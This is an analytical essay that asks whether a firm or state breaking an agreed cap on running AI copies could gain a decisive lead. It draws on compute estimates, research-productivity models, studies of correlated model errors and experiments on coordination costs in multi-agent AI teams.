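# Whether running extra AI copies would give a treaty-breaker a decisive edge

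## The question, the argument and its terms

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and whoever has the file can run it many times at once. Each running process is a copy, or instance, of the model. Firms or states that want to slow AI development, or to keep any one of them from getting too far ahead, could agree on a cap on how many copies each may run.

Suppose five firms agree to run at most one million AI copies each. One of them, the defector, runs ten million, while the other four, the compliant parties, keep to the cap. The defector now has ten times the digital workforce of any single rival and two and a half times that of all four together. If it uses these copies to improve AI, the better AI may speed up the next round of improvement, and the defector may get so far ahead that nothing its rivals do makes a difference. But most of the nine million extra copies may instead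 repeat each other's work or wait for the same experiments, and the defector may end up a few months ahead of rivals who then notice and respond.

The excess factor, k, is the number of copies the defector runs divided by the number one compliant party runs, which is 10 in this case. With a hundred compliant parties instead of four, k would still be 10, but the defector would run only a tenth as many copies as the others combined. k can also be defined as a ratio of research effort, which may be much smaller. A defector that uses all nine million extra copies to answer customers' questions has a k of 10 in copies and 1 in research.

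### How hardware sets the number of copies

The basic rule in *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AIs the world could run at first, is to divide the available computing power by what one AI needs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies as A × K_inf / c. K_inf is inference compute, the computing power that a developer uses to run copies. The computing power one copy needs at the outset is c, and A is software quality, which starts at 1 and rises as the software needs less computing power to run. So a firm can run ten times as many copies with ten times the inference chips, or with the same chips once its software is ten times as efficient. A firm that had been using a tenth of its chips for inference could also do it without buying more, by moving the rest to inference, though it would have no chips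 left for experiments.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in October 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that many Nvidia H100 chips) for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At that rate, OpenAI could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. After checking this range against usage figures, Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

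The number of workers this equals depends on how many tokens count as a day's work. If a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in a working day, it equals 80 million workers. But on software tasks from the evaluator METR, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for what takes a person eight hours, which lowers the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A digital worker here is a quantity of work, so these figures don't strictly count running processes. Still, a cap of one million would probably have limited what a single firm could run on its hardware in 2025.

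### More copies, faster copies, smarter copies

Counting AI copies is hard even for an inspector with full access to the data centre. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability, points out that AI agents can copy, split and merge. What looks like one agent is often several instances of several models.

The same chips can also run many slow copies or a few fast ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, considers 1,000 specialised chips of a kind it projects for 2027, running a model with ten trillion parameters (the numbers in the model's file). If each chip holds the whole model and handles 440 streams of work at once, the hardware runs 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. Spreading the model over ten chips, with only ten streams per group of chips, gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is then 30 times as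 fast, but total output falls to about a fifteenth.

A firm could stay under a cap on copies and use extra chips to run each copy faster. For research, this may help more than adding copies, since more copies would not speed up a long chain of reasoning steps.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more automated researchers, from capability gains, which make each researcher better. A developer can trade one for the other. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, running twice as many copies doubles output, and using the additional compute for training instead doubles it too. An excess factor of 10 therefore describes the defector's whole advantage only if both sides run the same model at the same speed.

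### Copies or chips, open or hidden

Published proposals tend to limit something other than copies. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) examine how a company divides its compute. In their example, the share for research to make AI more capable drops from 66% to 20%. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence, AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Nations in the scenario use a cap-and-trade system for compute to hold growth to one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

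A cap on copies limits how the parties use chips they already own, so a party can break it faster than a cap on the chips themselves. With the chips in place, going from one million copies to ten million means loading the model onto more machines, which might take days. Under a cap on chips, the defector must first obtain the hardware and house it, and Finke gives around four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A list of further work on *Plan A* takes up the researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that capacity held back only by a rule is "dry tinder", which its owners can quickly redirect if the regime breaks down. But compliant parties with idle chips can also go from one million copies to ten million in days, once they know they need to.

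In an open breach, the other parties know at once. The defector can use everything it has, but its head start lasts only until they follow. A hidden breach can go on until someone finds it, but secrecy limits its size. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, and Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Under a cap on copies, a defector could also cheat by running extra copies inside a declared data centre and misreporting what the chips are doing.

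### Kinds of lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of an agreed pause between two AI powers, distinguishes three measures of a lead. The capability gap is the distance between the two programmes. The calendar lag is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's own advances and that contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Finke puts the real calendar lag of Chinese models behind American ones at around seven months.

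Outgrowing one's rivals means growing faster than all of them combined until their share of the total is negligible. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the threshold is a country producing more than 99% of world output. An economy that starts with a quarter of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the world doubles every two years, would pass 99% after a little over sixteen years. The difference in growth has to last that long, though. By Forethought's figure, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, but the rest of the world's share did not become negligible.

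In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination". An actor could gain such an advantage by outgrowing everyone else or through military superiority. How large the advantage must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

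One historical candidate for a decisive edge is the American atomic monopoly after 1945. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle that disagreement, but the monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. It is therefore an example of a containable lead, one that rivals can match or neutralize before its holder turns it into lasting dominance.

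### The argument in five premises

Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the general worry that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Breaking a cap would lead to such an advantage only if five things were true.

1. **Extra copies add useful work.** The nine million have to find things to do that the first million were not already doing, and the effort of dividing up the work must not eat the gain.
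2. **No other input holds that work back.** Research also needs chips for experiments, data, and sometimes months of physical testing. More running processes do not supply these by themselves.
3. **The faster pace widens the gap.** A defector could work faster than its rivals and still find each further improvement so much harder than the last that its lead levels off.
4. **Rivals cannot catch up by imitation or trade.** This is where Forethought is most unsure in the case of countries. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.
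5. **The defector can turn the gap into dominance before others respond.** The others might drop the cap themselves, or try to cut off the defector's supply of chips. So the time they need to find out and act has to be longer than the time the defector needs to win.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (a figure for illustration only), all five would hold about a third of the time. It also matters which premise fails. If the extra copies add little, the defector gains hardly any lead, whereas if only the last premise fails, the defector may be very far ahead and still contained. The gap would not have to widen much, however, if a small lead were enough to produce some overwhelming weapon.

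If the argument holds, actors who copy without limit come to dominate those who hold back. A cap could not last, because each party would gain by breaking it first and lose badly by being late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of hardware for verifying AI agreements, compares types of agreement to find which gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. If extra copies give only a modest edge, a cap can survive some cheating, provided the other parties detect large breaches in time.

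### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu describe the progress of AI software with an equation that helps to keep the early premises apart:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

Software improves at a rate equal to a constant, times a term for how advanced it already is, times a term for the research effort put into improving it.

- **A** is software quality. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work, for instance by running twice as many copies.
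- **dA/dt** is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- **F** is research effort. It combines thinking, whether by people or by copies, with experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, for example by training small models.
- **λ** (lambda) is the parallelization exponent, which gives the return on working in parallel. At λ = 1, ten times the effort means ten times the speed. At λ = 0.5 it means only about 3.2 times.
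- **φ** (phi) is the idea-difficulty exponent, which gives the effect of past progress on the next step. At φ = 1, steady effort raises A by the same percentage every year. Below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same form with 1 − β in place of φ and notes that this form is common in the economics of innovation. Estimates of the exponents for AI software are still rough.

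F can grow through a feedback loop, because better software lets the same chips run more copies, and more copies mean more research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likens this to population growth, with the number of automated researchers staying fixed unless efficiency improves. A binding cap keeps that number fixed even when efficiency does improve. A compliant party whose software becomes three times as efficient may not run three times as many copies, though it can use the spare chips for experiments or for faster copies. The defector has no such limit, so its excess factor can rise from 10 to 30 without new chips.

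Whether extra copies add useful work depends largely on λ. Whether something else holds them back depends on how thinking and experiments combine inside F, and whether the gap widens depends on φ and the feedback loop. Imitation does not appear, since each party's A depends only on its own past progress and effort. Gan's model adds a separate term for imitation, in which the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining capability gap each month on top of the progress from its own research.

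## What more copies add when each works alone

The defector's nine million extra copies add most when each has a job that does not depend on the others. If each copy serves one customer at a time, an excess factor of 10 means ten times the output, as long as there are enough customers. The same is true of some research work, such as cleaning a thousand separate datasets. When many copies work on the same problem, ten times as many usually achieve less than ten times as much.

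### Searching with a checker

Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a proof that a computer program can verify. If each copy succeeds with probability p and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all fail. With p = 1%, ten copies have a 9.6% chance, 100 copies have 63%, and 1,000 are almost certain to succeed.

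The gain from breaking the cap therefore depends on how hard the problem is. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it, a compliant party's million copies will almost certainly find the solution. At one in a million, the compliant party has a 63% chance, and the defector, with ten million copies, is nearly certain to succeed. At one in a billion, the compliant party has about a 0.1% chance and the defector about 1%, so the defector would solve ten times as many such problems but still fail at almost all of them. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, more copies don't help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar objection to the standard research equation, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading researcher.

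Real problems vary in difficulty, and the easy ones are solved first. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tries to explain a 2024 result by Brown and colleagues, in which the average success rate on mathematics problems followed a power law in the number of attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives a version in which the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts falls roughly as n^(−α). The exponent α is small if many of the problems are ones the model solves only very rarely. For illustration, if α were 0.3, making ten times as many attempts would halve the unsolved share.

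Brown and colleagues made as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. Extending such curves to ten million attempts is risky. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that the same data are consistent with many different curves beyond the number of attempts made.

### Picking the best attempt

Often no program can verify an answer, but someone can rank the attempts and keep the best. If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the figures are about 2.5, 3.2 and 3.9. If a compliant party makes a million attempts and a defector makes ten million, their expected bests are about 4.9 and 5.3, so the defector's best is less than half a standard deviation better.

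Estimates of how much extra copies add depend heavily on whether the value of research ideas is assumed to follow a normal distribution. If a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, the distribution has a heavier tail and extra attempts add more. With a Pareto distribution of exponent 2, for instance, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the expected value of the best idea by 3.2.

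In either case someone has to recognise the best attempt. When no one can, a common method is to take the copies' most common answer, but its accuracy soon stops improving as copies are added. Bay and Yearick analysed records in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and that share hardly rose after about 64 attempts. When a larger model made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of easier school problems, the figures were 100% and 87%.

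A vote among many copies of a model usually picks the answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among a thousand copies is almost always wrong, which is worse than using a single copy. These models were weak by current standards, but a stronger model has the same problem on any question where its most common answer is wrong.

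Some AI research is easy to check. Researchers can run tests on code, though bad code can pass them. It is harder to check whether a new training method will still work in a much larger model, and that takes an experiment.

### Copies that share their mistakes

The formula for checked search assumes independent attempts, and averaging many judgments also works best when their errors are independent. If the errors of n judgments have a correlation of ρ with each other, the judgments carry as much information as this many independent ones:

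n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between judgments, ρ, is 0.1, ten judgments are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 9.2. Adding more judgments can never raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is ten.

Copies of one model run from the same file of numbers, so they tend to misjudge the same things. Models also produce text with some randomness, which is close to independent from run to run. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, repeated answers from one model scattered independently around a shared bias. Averaging answers from more copies reduces the scatter but leaves the bias. If a model's guesses centre on 150 when the true value is 100, the average from a million copies will be very close to 150, and using ten million copies will bring it closer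 to 150, not to 100.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, put this in terms of information. Write H(Y|X) for the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once one has read the question X. For a yes-or-no question with even odds this is one bit. Each agent's output can remove some of the uncertainty, but all the outputs together cannot remove more than there was:

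I(Z₁, …, Zₙ; Y | X) ≤ H(Y|X)

Here Z₁ to Zₙ are the outputs, and the left side is the information they jointly give about the answer. That information depends on how much each output adds to the ones before it, so Yang and colleagues count "effective channels", which are sources that do not repeat one another. In their model, if each new channel has a chance α of uncovering any given piece of missing evidence, K channels leave at most a fraction (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty. With α = 0.5, three channels leave at most an eighth.

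The bound holds for any group of agents and gives no indication of how soon identical ones start to repeat each other. For that, Yang and colleagues ran groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, using three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The agents either voted or debated for four rounds. The best average accuracy at any group size was:

| Group | Vote | Debate |
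|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different prompts | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, same prompt | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and prompts | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Sixteen identical agents reached 65.3% by voting, while two agents with different models and prompts reached 67.7%. Adding more agents stopped helping at about four for identical agents and about eight for mixed groups. The same-model figures are averages over the three models, so part of the mixed groups' advantage may come from the best of the three.

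### Making copies different

A defector could vary its ten million copies by giving them different prompts, training or tools.

Different prompts are easy to write, but in this experiment they added only about half a point when all agents ran the same model, compared with more than five points when the models differed as well. Different models are harder to get, since the defector has to train them or settle for weaker ones. Other studies also find that they help less than Yang and colleagues' results suggest. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.83 between the biases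 of different models, or 0.60 to 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Using better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors.

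Giving the copies tools is more promising, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. A copy that has run an experiment has information that the others lack, even if they all share the same biases. The voting studies are also close to the worst case for extra copies, because every agent answers the same question. A firm with ten million copies would give most of them different questions.

Compliant parties can vary their copies too. If a million varied copies already cover most of the useful ways to attack a problem, the defector's ten million add little. Diversity widens the defector's edge only if the defector can keep finding new approaches as it adds copies.

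### Steps that have to wait

Some steps cannot start until others have finished. A researcher has to see the result of one experiment before choosing the next. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on speed. If a fraction s of a task is strictly sequential and n copies divide the rest perfectly, they finish the task faster than a single copy by a factor of

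1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of a task must be done sequentially (s = 10%), ten copies are 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred copies are 9.2 times as fast. No number of copies can be more than ten times as fast, because the sequential tenth still takes as long as before. On such a task, a compliant party with a million copies is already almost at this limit, so the defector's extra nine million save almost no time.

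Amdahl's law limits how soon one project finishes. Besides running faster copies, the defector can get around this limit by starting more projects at once. A firm with ten times the copies might run ten times as many projects, each as slow as before. That helps if the projects are independent and worth doing, but much less if each depends on the results of the last.

### Duplicated research and λ

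Researchers who work at the same time also get in each other's way. Two teams may pursue the same idea, or one team's result may make another's work pointless. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and it is the reason to expect a parallelization exponent λ below 1 in the research equation. The defector's gain in speed depends heavily on the value:

| λ | Speed with 10 times the effort | Speed with 100 times the effort | Effort needed to double the speed |
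|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 40 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 2 times |

So if all of the defector's copies did research and nothing else held them back, the defector would work 2.0 to 6.3 times as fast as a compliant party, for λ between 0.3 and 0.8. The evidence does little to narrow this wide range.

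Economists estimate λ by comparing how fast a technology improved with how much research went into it. In most fields research effort and technology have both grown steadily, so it is hard to tell whether progress is slow because researchers duplicate each other's work (a low λ) or because ideas are getting harder to find (a low φ). *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) finds a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and productivity in the US from 1948 to 2014, and estimates that this leaves the 67 yearly data points with about as much information as three. Its best estimate of λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which is too imprecise to rule out zero. A λ of zero would mean that the number of researchers made no difference.

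Other values come from different methods:

- **About 0.2.** Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combine many earlier estimates and get this average. They find some publication bias, and higher values where studies measure research by labour.
- **0.39, with a standard error of 0.08.** This is Erdil and colleagues' estimate for the chess program Stockfish, the field where they had the best data. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform, so it may tell us more about testing than about thinking.
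- **0.75 or 1.** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who also use 1. Both values are assumptions.

For computer vision, where they had much less data, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0.

The lowest values of λ have implausible consequences if they hold at every scale. At λ = 0.2, a thousand researchers would make progress only four times as fast as one, and at λ = 0.4 about 16 times as fast. Most people who have worked in a large laboratory would probably estimate a larger speedup.

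None of these estimates comes from AI copies, whose λ could be higher or lower than people's. A fast-growing field may have to hire less able researchers, as Erdil and colleagues point out, and this can make λ look lower than it is. Copies of one model avoid this problem because the millionth is as able as the first. But they are also more likely than people to think of the same idea, which would mean more duplication.

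λ may not even be a constant. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that it is implausible for every doubling of research effort to speed up progress by the same proportion without limit. Using more effort at once takes methods that themselves have to improve. The LessWrong version of the same essay gives Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents as an example. It adds that such methods have historically kept up well enough, but might not if AI made research effort grow extremely fast. A sudden jump from one million copies to ten million would be just such a case.

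The form of the equation matters as much as the value of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes an alternative in which the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. If that held for copies, ten million would make progress only 17% faster than one million, whereas they would be twice as fast even with λ = 0.3.

### Eight research agents against one

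*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) directly measures what more agents add to a machine-learning task. Their system, built at Meta, works on 30 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle. A central program keeps a collection of candidate solutions and hands them to subagents, which are copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each subagent tries to improve a solution or combine two, then returns the result for scoring. The score is the percentile the final solution would have reached among the human competitors.

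| Subagents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

After 72 hours, eight subagents were 12.5 percentile points ahead of one but not clearly better than four, given standard errors of about 3.4 points. With eight subagents, replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 added almost ten points after 24 hours, much more than the 0.6 points gained by going from four subagents to eight.

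Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran the system with two subagents and fitted a formula to all four sets of results:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1)

P is the percentile, t the time in hours and N the number of subagents. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives the 63rd percentile for one subagent after 72 hours and the 78th for eight, close to the measured scores. Because N appears inside a logarithm, each doubling of the subagents adds less to the score than the previous doubling.

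The advantage looks larger when measured in time. Eight subagents scored higher after three hours than one did after 24, so they reached that score more than eight times as fast. By the formula, they needed a little over four hours to match what one subagent scored in 72. Scores rise slowly with time as well, so a modest gain in score can be worth days of work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that the wider search kept the system from getting stuck on mediocre solutions.

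This advantage shrinks as the numbers grow. If the formula held for millions of subagents, far more than it was fitted to, ten million would need about 36 hours to get as far as one million would in 72. Ten times as many subagents would be only twice as fast, as with λ = 0.3, even though the same formula makes eight subagents more than eight times as fast as one. This is not a forecast, but it shows how λ can be high for a small team and low for a huge one.

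The experiment probably overstates what copies alone contribute, because each subagent had its own chip, so eight of them could run eight times as many experiments. The gains also depended on a reliable checker. In a version where the agents reported their own scores, the percentile stayed at about 57 between 24 and 72 hours, while in the main version it rose from 71.8 to 76.0.

In another version, eight agents worked alone, starting from scratch each time without seeing the others' solutions, and the system submitted the best result. The results improved quickly for the first few hours and then levelled off, reaching 65.2 after 72 hours. A single subagent that could build on its own earlier solutions reached 63.5.

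## What coordination among copies costs

In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' experiment, subagents did better when they could build on each other's solutions. Sharing took little effort because a central program stored and scored every solution. On most large projects, the copies themselves have to divide up the work, tell each other what has changed and fix each other's mistakes. The effort this takes can grow faster than the number of copies.

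### Channels, context and errors

If every copy can talk to every other, n copies have n(n − 1)/2 channels between them. Ten copies have 45 channels, a hundred have 4,950, and a million have about 500 billion. The defector's ten million copies would have about 50 trillion, a hundred times as many as a million copies have.

Large organisations avoid this with a hierarchy. If each manager directs ten others, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers, and ten million workers need about 1.1 million managers in seven. Managers make up a tenth of the total in both cases, so the defector's only added burden is one extra layer. But a manager can pass on only a summary of what ten others know. If, for illustration, each layer passed on 90% of the important information, 53% would survive six layers and 48% seven.

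A copy that joins a project halfway also has to learn what the others have done and keep up with their changes. Copies can pass on mistakes along with information. If a task takes 100 steps, each done correctly 99% of the time, and nobody checks the work, the result is right only 37% of the time. Checking can catch many of these mistakes, but it takes copies away from other work, and the next step may have to wait until it is done.

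### The Universal Scalability Law

Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, gives a formula for these costs. He first derived it in 1993 for computer systems in which many processors share the work:

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

N is the number of copies, and C(N) is their combined output divided by the output of one copy. The parameter α measures contention, the time copies spend waiting for something they share, such as a file only one can edit at a time. The parameter β measures coherency, Gunther's term for the work of keeping each pair of copies consistent with each other.

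If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and output levels off at 1/α. If β is above zero, output peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β) and then falls. The research equation with exponent λ doesn't allow for this decline, because more effort never slows progress in it.

With α = 0.03 and β = 0.0001, two values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

| Copies | Output, relative to one copy |
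|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 98 (the peak) | 20.2 |
| 400 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 |

A thousand copies in one team would produce slightly less than ten copies would. Gunther connects this to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* uses the same formula to advise leaders of growing companies to involve as few people as possible in each decision.

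Nobody has measured α or β for millions of AI copies, but the formula shows how small they would have to be for extra copies to give a large advantage. If β is zero and α is one in a million, a million copies produce 500,000 times as much as one copy, and ten million produce about 909,000 times as much. Ten times as many copies would therefore give the defector only 1.8 times the output. For the defector to get nine times the output, α would have to be about one in a hundred million.

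This limit applies to a single team working on shared material. With the values in the table, the defector would do best to run about 100,000 separate teams of 98 copies, compared with 10,000 such teams for a compliant party. If the teams worked independently, the defector would still produce ten times as much. Coordination overhead therefore matters most when the defector wants to finish one large project sooner.

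### Small teams on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured these costs for small teams of AI agents, which are copies that work through a task step by step with tools such as web search. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
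- **Centralized:** an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralized:** the agents debate with each other directly.
- **Hybrid:** the agents have an orchestrator and can also talk to each other.

Most teams had three agents besides any orchestrator. A team got the same total budget as the single agent, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial on average. The first version, from December 2025, covered four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and a revision in 2026 added two on software and computer administration. These are the average success rates in the revised version:

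| Benchmark | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web browsing | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Computer administration | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis splits easily because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In the planning benchmark, the task is to craft an object in the game Minecraft. A single agent could do this in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. Teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

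Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, the effect was close to zero (−0.3%). Teams also needed many more rounds of reasoning: about 26 for decentralized teams and 44 for hybrid ones, compared with 7 for a single agent. A team of ten would need about 157, according to a curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to these averages. They tested at most nine agents, though, so the curve is weak evidence of how many rounds a hundred agents would need and no evidence for a million.

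Because the budgets were equal, the experiment is a good test of how much coordination hurts performance, but it tells us little about how much a defector would gain. Three agents had to share one agent's tokens in the experiment, whereas the defector's extra copies have their own computing power. The defector can also give a sequential task to a single copy and use the rest elsewhere. The extra copies then don't help with that task, but they don't cause the drop in performance seen in the planning benchmark.

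### How the study's claims changed

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The author list, the 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and the main statistical results are almost identical to those in the first version, but some of its best-known claims are weaker. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary that Kim and Liu (2026) wrote for Google in January, came before the revision and still has the older figures.

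One of those claims was that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that an orchestrator holds this to 4.4 times. According to the revision, the 17.2 figure is an estimate, made from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, since a single agent already failed on 53% of tasks. Independent teams failed on 63%, and the amplification measured by failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

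The other claim was that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The statistical support for this looked very strong in the first version (p < 0.001). The revision added benchmarks and accounted for the fact that results from the same benchmark are not independent. The term that produces the threshold was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105).

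Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their most robust finding, but the result that passes the stricter test is the much less surprising one that a single agent's success predicts success in general. The threshold did correctly predict whether teams would help in 15 of the 16 cases on the two added benchmarks. However, decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. In the published abstract, they call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

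The models are also old by now. The newest of the nine in the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and another, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was retired before the researchers could run the added benchmarks. They also tested three newer models on web browsing. The best kind of team improved on a single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2 and by about 40% with two Gemini 3.0 models, compared with an average of 9% for the older models. None of the three scored above 45% alone, so these results fit the rule, but they give little reason to think that better models benefit less from teams.

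Performance also fell in other tests of small groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) finds that models that do well alone often do worse when they have to collaborate.

### The large teams of 2026

While these researchers were testing teams of two to nine agents, software companies were running hundreds at once. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor used hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. The agents worked for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Across this and similar projects, Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens.

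In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file that they had to lock before editing. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got as much done as two or three. In Gunther's formula, with β at zero, that corresponds to an α of 0.3 to 0.5, at least ten times the value in the example above. Cursor then removed the locks, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

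Separating the roles solved most of this. Planners broke the project into tasks and could appoint other planners to handle parts of it. Each worker finished one task without talking to the other workers. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and combined the workers' output, but dropped it because it became a bottleneck.

Cursor's browser was only a demonstration. The company's chief executive said that it "kind of works", according to Fortune (2026). In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that the system ran thousands of agents and that Cursor expected the code to have flaws.

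In February, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a smaller team and gave more detail about costs. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux for three types of processor. Willison quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation".

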